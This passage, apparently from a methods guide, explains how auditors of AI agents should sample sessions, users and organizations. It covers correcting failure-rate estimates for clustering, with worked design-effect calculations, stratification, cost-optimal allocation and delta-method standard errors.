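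An auditor who drew whole organizations but corrected only for users would get a design effect of 4.8, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.6. The correction should therefore use the largest unit the auditor drew. To estimate ρ_o, the pilot must cover many organizations, with several users in each.

### When to correct for clustering

Correlation between a user's sessions does not by itself require the auditor to correct for it. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, call the belief that it does a common misconception. They give the example of estimating a population's mean from a random sample of its members. Even if people in the same region are alike, the ordinary standard error is correct, because the estimate's error comes only from which members were sampled.

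When an auditor draws 1,000 sessions one by one from the complete log of 40,000, including one of a user's sessions has almost no effect on whether the others are included. If the sample is used to estimate only that month's failure rate, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, however similar each user's sessions are. An auditor who applied the pilot's design effect of 4.9 to this sample would report an interval more than twice as wide as necessary.

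Abadie and colleagues describe sampling in two stages. Each cluster enters the sample with probability *q*, and then each record in the chosen clusters enters with some further probability. A correction for sampling is needed only if *q* is below 1, because the sample then leaves out whole clusters. The usual formula assumes that *q* is close to zero. If the auditor judges every session in 50 of 100 organizations, the formula gives roughly twice the true variance, because half the organizations contribute no sampling error.

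A reader cannot tell from the data which case applies. Two auditors could have identical files of 1,000 sessions, with the same estimated ρ, and need different standard errors because one sampled sessions and the other sampled users. The audit report therefore has to describe how the auditor drew the sample.

The answer also depends on whom the claim is about. Anglin advises asking whether the available texts are the whole population of interest or a sample from a larger one. In an agent audit, a claim about last month's sessions concerns a fixed population. But a claim about users who will join next year treats last month's users as a sample of possible users, so a different set of users would have produced a different rate.

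| How the auditor chose sessions | That month's own rate | New users at the same organizations | New organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged every session | No sampling error | Correct for users | Correct for organizations |
| Drew sessions one by one | No correction | Correct for users | Correct for organizations |
| Drew whole users | Correct for users | Correct for users | Correct for organizations |
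| Drew whole organizations | Correct for organizations | Correct for organizations | Correct for organizations |

Drawing sessions one by one improves precision even for claims about the future, because it spreads the sample over many users. In a random sample of 1,000 sessions from the invented month, for each session there are on average 0.5 others from the same user and 9.5 from that user's colleagues. With the correlations above, the design effect for a claim about new organizations is about 1.3, and the standard error is 0.85 points.

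Judging all 40,000 sessions would reduce that standard error only to about 0.42 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having data from only 100 organizations. The 0.42 figure also doesn't account for changes in the agent or in the kind of customer who signs up.

Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between attending college and earnings in a sample of 2.6 million people from the US census, with the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia as 52 clusters. The standard error was 0.0012 without a correction for clustering and 0.0269 with the usual one. Their own method, which takes into account that the sample includes every state, gave 0.0035. An auditor can't use that method for a plain failure rate, because it was built for comparing treated and untreated people. But the example shows that applying the usual correction as a precaution can also mislead, by making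 the standard error far too large.

When an audit compares two versions of an agent, it also matters how sessions were assigned to each version. If a vendor gives the new version to whole organizations, the comparison needs a correction for similarity within organizations, even when the auditor draws sessions one by one, because all of an unusual customer's sessions fall on the same side of the comparison.

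### SharpInsight's false alarms

SharpInsight's log shows what happens when an analyst ignores this similarity. Ren and Ahn wanted an automatic check that would block a new version of their agent if it made any of seven measures worse. To test the check, they randomly split all 1,136 users into two halves and compared them, repeating the process 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the check reported was a false alarm.

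The first test treated all 8,537 turns as independent. It flagged any difference at least twice its standard error, which should happen by chance about 4.6% of the time for one measure. With seven unrelated measures, about 28% of splits should produce at least one false alarm, but 98% did.

Ren and Ahn then switched to a test that accounted for users. They used half of the splits to set a separate alarm threshold for each measure. On the other half, at least one of the seven measures raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time, down from 98%. Some of this improvement comes from the new thresholds, since even a perfect test with the old threshold could have had a false alarm rate of about 28%. But clustering has to explain most of the gap between 28% and 98%.

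The false-alarm rates also contain enough information to estimate a design effect for each measure. If the true variance is *D* times what the test assumes, the test's results spread √*D* times as widely as they should, and

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Solving for *D* gives the last column:

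| Measure | Usual level | False alarms, per-turn test | False alarms, calibrated test | Implied design effect (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 36% | 0.9% | 5 |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 30% | 0.3% | 4 |
| Response time, normal mode | 40 s | 63% | 0.9% | 17 |
| User repeats a request | 13.6% | 76% | 0.8% | 43 |
| User repeats a request after a failure | 51.5% | 18% | 0.6% | 2 |
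| Agent names its operating company unprompted | 1.6% | 34% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Agent uses its file-summary template wrongly | 1.1% | 24% | 0.5% | 3 |

These figures are derived and assume that the test results follow a normal curve, which a few very heavy users could distort. The largest figure, 43, is also the least certain, because a false-alarm rate of 75% instead of 76% would lower it to 39.

A separate check supports the design effect of 4.8 for failed turns. Ren and Ahn planted failures in one half of the users to see how large an increase the calibrated test could detect. The test detected a rise of 3.2 percentage points 80% of the time. A standard calculation using that design effect and the calibrated test's false-alarm rate gives about 3.0 points. If turns had been independent, an ordinary test at the 5% level could have detected a rise of about 1.1 points.

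The design effect of 43 also implies that some SharpInsight users had far more turns than the average of 7.5, which is consistent with Ren and Ahn's remark that a few heavy users can move a rate. If every user had exactly 7.5 turns, the design effect could not exceed 7.5, even if each user's turns were identical.

The column also shows that a single design effect isn't enough for a whole audit. For the same users and turns, the design effect is about 5 for failures and about 43 for repeated requests. Repeating a request may be partly a personal habit, while failures depend more on the agent. An auditor who measures several kinds of failure should estimate ρ separately for each.

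### Failures that persist in a repository

In public repositories, misalignment episodes also cluster across consecutive coding sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that the probability of an episode in a session was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository contained one and 0.336 if it did not.

The difference between the two is about 0.18. By the earlier formulas, this is the correlation between neighboring sessions, provided that both have the same overall chance of an episode. The study's 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories, or about 12.6 per repository. If every pair of sessions in a repository were as alike as neighbors are, the design effect would be

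$$1+(12.6-1)\times 0.18 \approx 3.1$$

The 20,574 sessions would then be worth about 6,600 independent ones for a claim about repositories in general.

This estimate may be too high because sessions months apart are probably less alike than neighboring ones. If the correlation shrank to 0.18 of its previous value with every further session, the design effect would be only about 1.4. But the estimate may also be too low because it treats all repositories as equally large. The 198 repositories from SWE-chat averaged 29 sessions, and the 1,441 from SpecStory averaged 10. Allowing for that difference alone raises the original estimate to about 3.7, and differences within each source would raise it further. Measuring the correlation between sessions further apart would help determine the design effect, and the study's public data should make this possible.

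Particular kinds of failure persist too. Among neighboring sessions that both had an episode, malformed commands or tool calls in one session made the same problem 4.10 times as likely as usual in the next. For faulty code the figure was 1.61. The study calls this ratio *lift*, and it is easy to mistake for the strength of clustering. If a share *p* of sessions has the problem, the correlation is

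$$\rho = (\text{lift}-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Malformed commands made up 2.9% of episodes and faulty code 17.8%. Using these figures as rough estimates of the shares of sessions gives correlations of about 0.09 for malformed commands and 0.13 for faulty code. Malformed commands have the larger lift but probably reduce precision less.

One very large repository can matter more than all the others. The repository of Entire.io, the company behind SWE-chat's logging tool, supplied about 2,880 of the roughly 18,000 sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Suppose ρ is 0.05, an assumed value, and ignore clustering in all the other repositories. The design effect is then

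$$1+\frac{2{,}880\times 2{,}879\times 0.05}{18{,}000} \approx 24$$

The 18,000 sessions therefore give about as much precision as 750 independent ones. The company's 2,880 sessions provide only about as much information as 20 independent sessions, but they still carry 16% of the weight in the overall rate.

Leaving that repository out would make the estimate more precise. If the other 706 repositories were all the same size, their 15,120 sessions would have a design effect of about 2 and give as much precision as roughly 7,500 independent sessions. Real repositories vary in size, so the gain would be smaller. The auditor would also be describing a different population, which may not suit the question. If the auditor only wants to describe those 18,000 sessions, the design effect of 24 doesn't matter.

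### A study with few sessions per user

Clustering is a smaller problem when most people contribute only once. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users of the open-source coding agent OpenHands. Users could rate the agent's work from one to five stars. Nearly 1,000 people rated a total of 1,747 sessions, and only 12.75% of those people rated more than one.

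The average rater therefore rated about 1.75 sessions. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, the usual formula gives a design effect of only 1.15. But a small group of raters rated many more sessions than average. If there were 1,000 raters, about 870 rated one session each, and the other 130 supplied the remaining 875 or so ratings. Chen and colleagues report that most of these repeat raters rated only two sessions, so the rest must have rated about a dozen or more each. The formula for unequal clusters then gives a design effect of at least 1.9. This is much lower than for the repeated requests at SharpInsight, but the standard error would still be nearly 40% larger than one calculated without accounting for users.

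Similarity within users affects the study's comparisons between agent versions less, because each new conversation received its version at random and the same person could use both. A demanding user who always gives three stars would tend to lower the ratings of both versions. SharpInsight's test put all of a user's turns in the same half, so such a user would have lowered the ratings in only that half.

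### Other figures called ICC

Papers on agents also use "intraclass correlation" (ICC) for clusters other than users. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in two benchmarks. Each question is a cluster, and the repeated attempts at it are the records. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents.

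A high value there means that the agent reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. Mustahsan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a single run then gives more information about what the agent can do. For an auditor estimating a failure rate, however, similarity within a cluster reduces precision. Benchmark values are also likely to be higher than values for users, because repeated runs hold the task fixed while a user's sessions involve different tasks. If an auditor applied a benchmark value of 0.5 to users with 20 sessions each, the design effect would be 10.5, about twice the pilot's.

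Their way of calculating the ICC is also unreliable for small clusters, because it measures the differences between questions by the variance of the questions' observed averages without subtracting the part due to chance. With 64 runs per question, this adds at most about 0.015 to the ICC. With three sessions per user, it would give an ICC of about 0.25 even if users did not differ at all. Analysis of variance avoids this error.

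*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents did scientific tasks under many configurations, which varied the information, time and model available. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. The remaining 46% is comparable to an ICC for runs that share a configuration, but it too comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose how much the configurations differed. Ren and Ahn's paper also reports an ICC of 0.86, which measures how closely two AI models agreed when they scored the same answers.

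The same arithmetic applies to any kind of cluster, and *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows its effect on real data. Żatuchin, who works for a company that studies how AI systems present brands, asked four models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each response named an individual person. The study sent each of 120 prompts 20 times, for 2,400 responses. Responses to the same prompt had an ICC of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the effective sample size was 407.

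That changed one of the study's conclusions. For nine questions asked both in English and in a local language, the models named someone in 36.7% of English responses and 15.6% of local-language responses. With 180 responses in each group, a test that treated them as independent would put the difference at more than four standard errors. After correcting for similarity among responses to the same prompt, Żatuchin found a p-value of 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 360 responses came from only nine pairs of questions, and repeating those questions would not have increased the number of pairs.

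## Deciding how many users to draw and how many sessions from each

An auditor with a fixed amount of reviewing time can read many sessions from a few users or a few sessions from many. Because one user's sessions tend to have similar outcomes, spreading the reviews over more users gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate. But each new user can take extra time, for instance if the auditor has to get permission or learn an unfamiliar codebase. The best number of sessions per user depends on this extra time and on the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar outcomes are within each user's sessions.

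### What a review costs

Published times for a person to review one agent trajectory range from about 10 minutes to nearly two hours. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in multi-agent systems, collects figures from earlier datasets. For one dataset, an annotator spent an average of 35 minutes on each trajectory and four later checks took 20 minutes each, or 115 minutes in total. For another, 184 trajectories took 84.3 person-hours, or about 27.5 minutes each.

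Some of the shorter times come from studies in which an AI judge had already marked possible errors. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing such judges, people who could see the judge's output took about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and 30 minutes on another that involved code. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which looks for fabricated information in industrial agents' work, took 8 to 12 minutes. They were shown a model's verdict and where it had found a problem, and this may have influenced their judgments as well as saved them time.

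Reading a long trajectory without help can take hours. The failed trajectories in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. In ordinary English, that many tokens is roughly 50,000 words, which takes more than three hours to read. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 propose likely error regions, which a person then checked. Zhao and colleagues used the same model to draft labels for their coding runs, which contained more than 63,000 steps, but two people still reviewed each failed run in full.

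An AI judge working alone is usually cheaper than human review. *MAADBench* reports a cost of about $1.80 per trajectory for a judge that used OpenAI's o1, a model about two years old. At the paper's assumed wage of $20 an hour, the 27.5-minute human review costs about $9 and the 115-minute one about $38.

Suppose reviewers in the invented month need 30 minutes for each session, plus 90 minutes for each new user.

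### Drawing sessions from the whole log

A simple random sample of sessions is the natural starting point, but it requires a complete list of sessions and the right to read any of them. If 6% of 600 sampled sessions failed, the 95% margin of error for that month's failure rate is ±1.9 points, even if sessions from the same user tend to be similar.

The drawback is that the 600 sessions would come from about 520 different users, so the reviewers would spend 300 hours on sessions and another 780 on getting to know users. If an AI judge does the reviewing, or the reviewers already know the product and have access to everything, most of that extra work disappears and there is little reason to choose another design.

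Studying rare failures requires a larger sample or a different design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a careful first review of about a hundred trajectories to learn how an agent fails, but warns that a hundred is too few to estimate a low failure rate precisely. If a type of failure occurs in 1% of sessions, a random sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of missing it entirely.

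Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that a study can sample many users, with few sessions from each, when a model reads the sessions. It covered roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 per person. The report describes which sessions were eligible, but it doesn't state whether Anthropic drew sessions directly or chose users first. With so few sessions per person, similarity within users should reduce precision only slightly, unless a few people supplied a large share of the sessions. Anthropic still allowed for this similarity in a regression by clustering the standard errors by user.

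In a study that large, the sampling frame matters far more than the sampling error. A random sample of 400,000 sessions would estimate a 6% failure rate to within 0.07 percentage points. But Anthropic left out sessions run through third-party code editors, software development kits or the "headless" mode, in which a user runs a single prompt from the command line. Much of that use is automated, and Anthropic can't follow it from beginning to end. If the excluded sessions were a quarter of the total and failed 10% of the time, the true rate for all sessions would be 7% instead of 6%.

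Consent and contracts can also limit who is in the sampling frame. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups studied usage data. METR's part covered about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot's data excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so no sample drawn from it could show how often the agent fails at companies on those plans.

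### Stratifying the sample

In a *stratified sample*, the auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws from every one. In the invented month, the auditor could take six sessions from each of the 100 organizations, so that every organization contributes its proper share.

Such a proportional sample usually makes the estimate of the overall failure rate only slightly more precise, because it removes only the variance between strata. If the correlation within organizations is 0.03, stratifying by organization removes about 3% of the variance, and the margin stays at about ±1.9 points. Stratifying by session length does no better in SharpInsight's log, where the difference between single-turn sessions (3.4% failure rate) and longer ones (about 9.4%) accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

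Stratifying helps more when the auditor can predict which sessions failed. Suppose an AI judge reads the whole month and flags 3,000 sessions. The judge is often wrong, so people review 600 sessions to find the true rate:

| AI judge's verdict | Sessions | Actually failed | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) | 144 |
| Not flagged | 37,000 | 600 (1.6%) | 456 |

The split comes from *Neyman allocation*, which gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of reviews. If stratum *h* has *N_h* sessions and a failure rate of *p_h*, its share of the reviews is

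$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Flagged sessions get about three times their proportional share of the reviews, because their outcomes are harder to predict. Most reviews still go to sessions that the judge passed, which contain a quarter of the failures. The margin of error falls from ±1.9 to ±1.2 points. A random draw would need about 1,430 sessions to reach the same margin.

Avoiding 830 half-hour reviews at $20 an hour saves about $8,300, so running the judge on all 40,000 sessions saves money only if it costs less than about 21 cents a session. At $1.80 a session it would cost $72,000, which would be worthwhile only if the auditor had other uses for the verdicts.

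*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds a smaller reduction in human reviews from varying the review rate across strata. When an LLM judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum (R² of 0.8) and poorly in another (0.1), having people review fewer cases from the first stratum cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

An auditor rarely knows the failure rates in advance, but can estimate them from a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns human checks on AI outputs, reviews 10 cases from each stratum and allocates the remaining reviews by a version of the Neyman formula. It adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each stratum's pilot counts. Without this adjustment, a stratum with 10 correct answers out of 10 would appear to have no variance and would get no more reviews. Even so, if an agent fails in 6% of a stratum's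 cases, a pilot of 10 has a 54% chance of finding no failures there, so the auditor should treat the resulting split as a rough guide.

When sessions have unequal chances of selection, each sampled session needs a weight equal to the number of sessions it represents. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) sampled 999 of 18,383 conversation segments, drawing equal numbers from strata of very different sizes. One rare stratum made up 3.6% of the population but a third of the sample. Each segment sampled from it represents about two in the population, while each from the largest stratum represents about 40 or more. An unweighted average would therefore describe only the 999 sampled segments.

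The auditor has to record the size of each stratum when drawing the sample. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) used a sample of SWE-chat sessions stratified by coding agent and session length. The study could correct for oversampling some agents, but not for session length, because the number of sessions in each length group could not be recovered from the released index.

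### Drawing users first

Some audits have to draw users first, because users may give consent individually or because learning a new user's setup for every session may take too much work. Drawing users first also makes sense when the audit's question is about users.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how users of OpenAI's Codex outside the company divided their work between kinds of task. They took a 4% sample of these users and calculated each user's mix before averaging across users. For confidence intervals, they repeatedly resampled the users, keeping each user's requests together.

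Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. They used a 0.1% sample of individual accounts, drawn only from people who had opted in to having their data used for training. They had to sample accounts rather than isolated requests to calculate the share of active users with at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more, which rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

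Privacy can be a reason to avoid this design, since many sessions from one person reveal more about them than one session each from many people. In its pilot, Anthropic drew a new random sample for each study, which makes it hard to combine studies to identify someone. It would reassess that risk if it began to support research that follows the same people over time. The outside researchers received only descriptions and totals, not conversations. A researcher with only totals can't measure how alike a user's sessions are, so whoever holds the data has to calculate the standard errors.

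After choosing a user, the auditor should draw sessions from across the whole month instead of taking ten in a row, because consecutive sessions often share a task. Survey researchers have the same problem with neighboring households. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) describes a health survey in Sierra Leone and Liberia that lacked the resources to map every household in its districts. The most efficient plan used as many clusters as possible, about 30, with 15 households in each. Mapping twice as many households per cluster and interviewing a random sample of about 12, instead of 15, would have given about the same precision. A session log already lists every session, so an auditor can spread the draw with almost no extra work.

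### Drawing organizations first

An auditor may need a contract with each customer before reading its sessions, or may need an administrator to turn on prompt recording, as in Cowork. In those cases, the practical design is to draw organizations first, then users within them, then sessions from those users.

Sampling a handful of organizations is usually the least precise design, because those few can easily differ from the rest. It can also be biased if customers can refuse. Suppose 40% of organizations would agree to an audit and their sessions fail 4% of the time, while the others' fail 7.3% of the time. If all are about the same size, the overall rate is 6%, but the audit's estimate would be about 4% however many sessions it covered. The auditor should therefore report how many organizations refused, and use log data that doesn't include prompt text, such as tool errors, to compare them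 with the organizations that agreed.

### Four ways to review 600 sessions

The pilot estimated the correlation within users at 0.20, or 0.10 without its two worst users. The comparison below uses 0.10 within users and assumes 0.03 between colleagues:

| Design | Users | Design effect | 95% margin | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 sessions at random | about 520 | 1.0 | ±1.9 points | 1,080 hours |
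| 60 users, 10 sessions each | 60 | 1.9 | ±2.6 points | 390 hours |
| 30 users, 20 sessions each | 30 | 2.9 | ±3.2 points | 345 hours |
| 6 organizations, 100 sessions each | 120 | 4.3 | about ±5 points | 480 hours, plus the cost of access |

The last row assumes 20 users per organization and 5 sessions per user. Multiplying the standard error by the usual 1.96 would give ±3.9 points. But an estimate of how much organizations vary is unreliable when it is based on only six of them, so the correct multiplier is 2.57, which gives ±5.1 points. With 30 or more users, the multiplier is close enough to 1.96 to make little difference.

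If the correlation within users were 0.20, the margins for the two user designs would widen to ±3.2 and ±4.2 points, and the first row would not change. An auditor who has no estimate of the correlation should therefore lean towards drawing more users.

### The best number of sessions per user

The designs in the table differ in cost, so a fairer comparison fixes the budget. Let each new user cost *c_u* minutes and each session *c_s* minutes. With *k* users and *m* sessions from each, the total cost *C* and the variance *V* of the failure rate are

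$$C = k(c_u + mc_s) \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]}{km}$$

where σ² is *p*(1 − *p*) and the bracket is the design effect. Multiplying the two removes *k*:

$$VC = \sigma^2\left[\frac{c_u(1-\rho)}{m} + c_s\rho m + c_u\rho + c_s(1-\rho)\right]$$

For any fixed budget, the *m* that makes this product smallest also makes the variance smallest. Only the first two terms depend on *m*. The first falls as *m* grows, because the cost of each user is spread over more sessions. The second rises, because the extra sessions repeat much of what the auditor already knows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

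$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_u}{c_s}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With 90 minutes per user, 30 minutes per session and a ρ of 0.10, the answer is √(3 × 9), or about 5. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so an auditor with more time should add users, not sessions per user. Here is what 300 hours would buy:

| Sessions per user | Users | Sessions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | ±3.8 points |
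| 3 | 100 | 300 | ±2.9 points |
| 5 | 75 | 375 | ±2.8 points |
| 10 | 46 | 460 | ±3.0 points |
| 20 | 26 | 520 | ±3.5 points |

Drawing 3 to 10 sessions per user works nearly as well as drawing 5, so rough estimates of reviewing time and ρ are good enough. If ρ were 0.20, the best number would be between 3 and 4. Drawing one session per user is the worst choice, because reviewers would spend three quarters of their time getting to know the users.

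Testing AI models involves a similar choice between adding new questions and repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that added new questions first. In that comparison, adding a question took no extra work beyond the call itself, so there was little reason to repeat questions.

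A similar formula works for three stages. If each organization costs *c_o* minutes, the best numbers of sessions per user and users per organization are

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_u}{c_s}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_u}{\rho_u-\rho_o}} \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_u}\cdot\frac{\rho_u-\rho_o}{\rho_o}}$$

Suppose a contract and access take 20 hours per organization. With correlations of 0.10 and 0.03, the auditor should take about six users from each organization and six sessions from each user. Each organization then takes 47 hours, so a 300-hour budget covers only six organizations, and the margin is about ±6.4 points. That is wider than the failure rate, so the auditor should look for a faster way to get access before planning the reviews.

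Sampling costs may also differ between organizations, for example when one shares its logs readily and another insists on supervised access. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) considers clusters with different costs and correlations, and finds it reasonable to take more people from clusters where each person costs less to include. If an audit takes extra sessions from an organization because they cost less, those sessions need smaller weights, or that organization will count for too much in the results.

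### Steps within long sessions

The formula for *m* also applies to steps within a session, with the session as the cluster. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a session and 2 minutes to judge each step. If a tenth of sessions have a 5% step failure rate and the rest never fail, the correlation between steps in a session is about 0.045. The best number of steps per session is then √(10 × 0.955/0.045), or about 15. The average session in the invented month has only 20 steps, so the reviewer may as well judge them all.

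Reviewers need to sample calls within very long sessions. Among TraceLab's coding sessions, the longest 1% had at least 1,438 tool calls. A reviewer could divide such a session into blocks of 15 consecutive calls and draw 10 blocks at random, with some from every part of the session so that the beginning and end are both covered. Reading consecutive calls reduces the time needed to understand each one. This sample can be used to estimate a step failure rate but not a session failure rate, because if only one of the 1,438 calls were faulty, the reviewer would have only about a 10% chance of catching it.

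Reviewing some parts of a session more closely than others can also help. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) examines this choice using case notes about clients. Choosing stages separately helps when outcomes vary more at some stages than others and the analyst can learn which, but it requires comparable estimates of that variation across stages. Choosing whole trajectories requires only a ranking of clients, and it still gave lower variance than spreading the labels evenly.

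Agents' decisive errors tend to come early, which is a reason to draw more early steps and give each one less weight afterwards. If an AI judge proposes where to look, the auditor should also draw some steps at random from the parts the judge skipped. Otherwise, the error rate would leave out every error the judge missed.

### Large and small clusters

The comparisons so far assume that all users and organizations are the same size. Suppose instead that three of the 100 organizations have 4,000 sessions each, and the other 97 share the remaining 28,000. An auditor who draws 20 organizations with equal probability has a 51% chance of missing all three large ones, although they account for 30% of sessions.

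*Sampling with probability proportional to size* avoids most of this. The auditor numbers all 40,000 sessions in order of organization, picks a random starting number from 1 to 2,000, and then counts forward in steps of 2,000. Each of the 20 numbers selects the organization it falls in. If organization *i* has *Mᵢ* of the *M* sessions, the auditor draws *k* organizations and then takes *m* sessions from each, a session's chance of selection is

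$$\frac{kM_i}{M}\times\frac{m}{M_i} = \frac{km}{M}$$

If the audit draws organizations with probability proportional to their number of sessions, then randomly draws the same number of sessions from each, organization size cancels out. Every session then has the same chance of selection and needs no weight. Reviewers also get the same amount of work from every organization, which makes the audit easier to schedule.

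An organization with more than 2,000 sessions is certain to be selected, and may be selected twice. It is simpler to include such organizations from the start and treat each as its own stratum. In this example, the auditor would take 60 sessions from each of the three large organizations, draw 14 of the others with probability proportional to size, and take 30 sessions from each. The total is still 600, and every session has a 1.5% chance of selection. Because the large organizations are always in the sample, they no longer add to the variation that comes from which organizations are drawn.

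The largest repository in SWE-chat supplies 16% of the sessions, so the same rule would always include it in a size-proportional draw of seven or more repositories.

If the auditor takes the same number of sessions from each chosen user and applies no weights, the method of choosing users also determines which average the sample estimates. If every user is equally likely to be chosen, the sample estimates the average of the users' failure rates, which was 17% in the earlier example with one heavy user. If each user's chance of being chosen is proportional to their number of sessions, it estimates the failure rate across all sessions, which was 8%.

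### One sample for two denominators

Audit reports often need both the session failure rate and the share of users affected, but a good sample for one can be poor for the other. In the invented month, an auditor who judges every session from 30 users can estimate the session failure rate to within 3.2 points. The auditor can estimate the share of users affected, which is 35%, only to within 17 points, because the sample covers only 30 users.

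Reducing the margin of error on the user rate to ±5 points would mean reading every session from about 300 of the 2,000 users, which is about 6,000 sessions and 3,000 hours of reading. A reviewer could save time by stopping at each user's first failure, but could not then estimate the session rate from the sample. For most audits, a precise user rate is practical only if a rule or an AI judge can screen all of the selected users' sessions.

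Another solution is to draw two samples. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in total. To follow individuals, it separately drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more, and included all their conversations. This second sample has 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users.

In the first sample, a conversation on a busy day was less likely to be selected than one on a quiet day. The second sample heavily overrepresents very active users. This suits a comparison between light and heavy users, but an auditor would need to weight the results to report the share of all users affected.

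One sample of users can give both an average across users and an average across all their usage, if the auditor records how much each person used the agent. Johnston and colleagues report both for engineers at customer organizations with good data on job titles. The average engineer produced 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. Codex's share of all these engineers' tokens combined was 88.3%, because the people who used Codex produced far more text than those who did not.

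## Computing and reporting the rate

After reviewers judge the sampled sessions, the auditor uses their verdicts to compute a failure rate and an interval. The rate takes one division, but the interval is harder because the simplest formula assumes many independent sessions, and an audit may have only a few users whose sessions resemble each other.

### Ten users by hand

Suppose an auditor draws ten users at random from a product with thousands of users and judges every session they had in November:

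| User | Sessions | Failures | Own rate | Failures expected at 16.7% | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.69 |
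| 8 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 1.17 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.67 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 3.33 | 3.67 | 13.44 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | mean 8.4% | 10 | 0 | 15.89 |

Failures occurred in 10 of the 60 sessions, a pooled rate of 16.7%. The mean of the users' individual failure rates is 8.4%, and 40% of users had at least one failure.

The formula for independent sessions gives the pooled rate a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. This is too small because the auditor drew ten users rather than 60 separate sessions. A different draw of users would have changed both the number of failures and the number of sessions. For this reason, *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015), on experiments with website users, treats a rate such as clicks per page view as a ratio of two averages, clicks per user and page views per user. Here the ratio is one failure per user divided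 by six sessions per user.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe how Microsoft calculates the error of such ratios. The *delta method* approximates the ratio by a straight line. Each user then pushes the rate up or down in proportion to the gap between their failures and the number they would have had at the overall rate. With *k* users, *n* sessions in total and a pooled rate *r*, the standard error is

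$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_i (f_i - r\,n_i)^2} = \frac{1}{60}\sqrt{\frac{10}{9}\times 15.89} = 7.0 \text{ points}$$

The variance is about 2.1 times what the simple formula gives, which is the design effect.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for ten users, as it was for the sample of six organizations. The *t distribution* with nine degrees of freedom gives 2.26, so the 95% interval is 16.7% plus or minus 15.8 points, or about 0.8% to 32.5%. Ignoring the grouping by user would have given 7.2% to 26.1%.

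The other two rates are easier because each user contributes one number. The standard error of the mean user rate is the standard deviation of the ten rates divided by √10, or 4.0 points. The share of users affected is a proportion, 4 out of 10, and the Wilson method described below gives it an interval of about 17% to 69%.

If the product had only 40 users, the sample would include a quarter of them. Those users would contribute no sampling error, so the standard error of the pooled rate would fall from 7.0 to 6.1 points.

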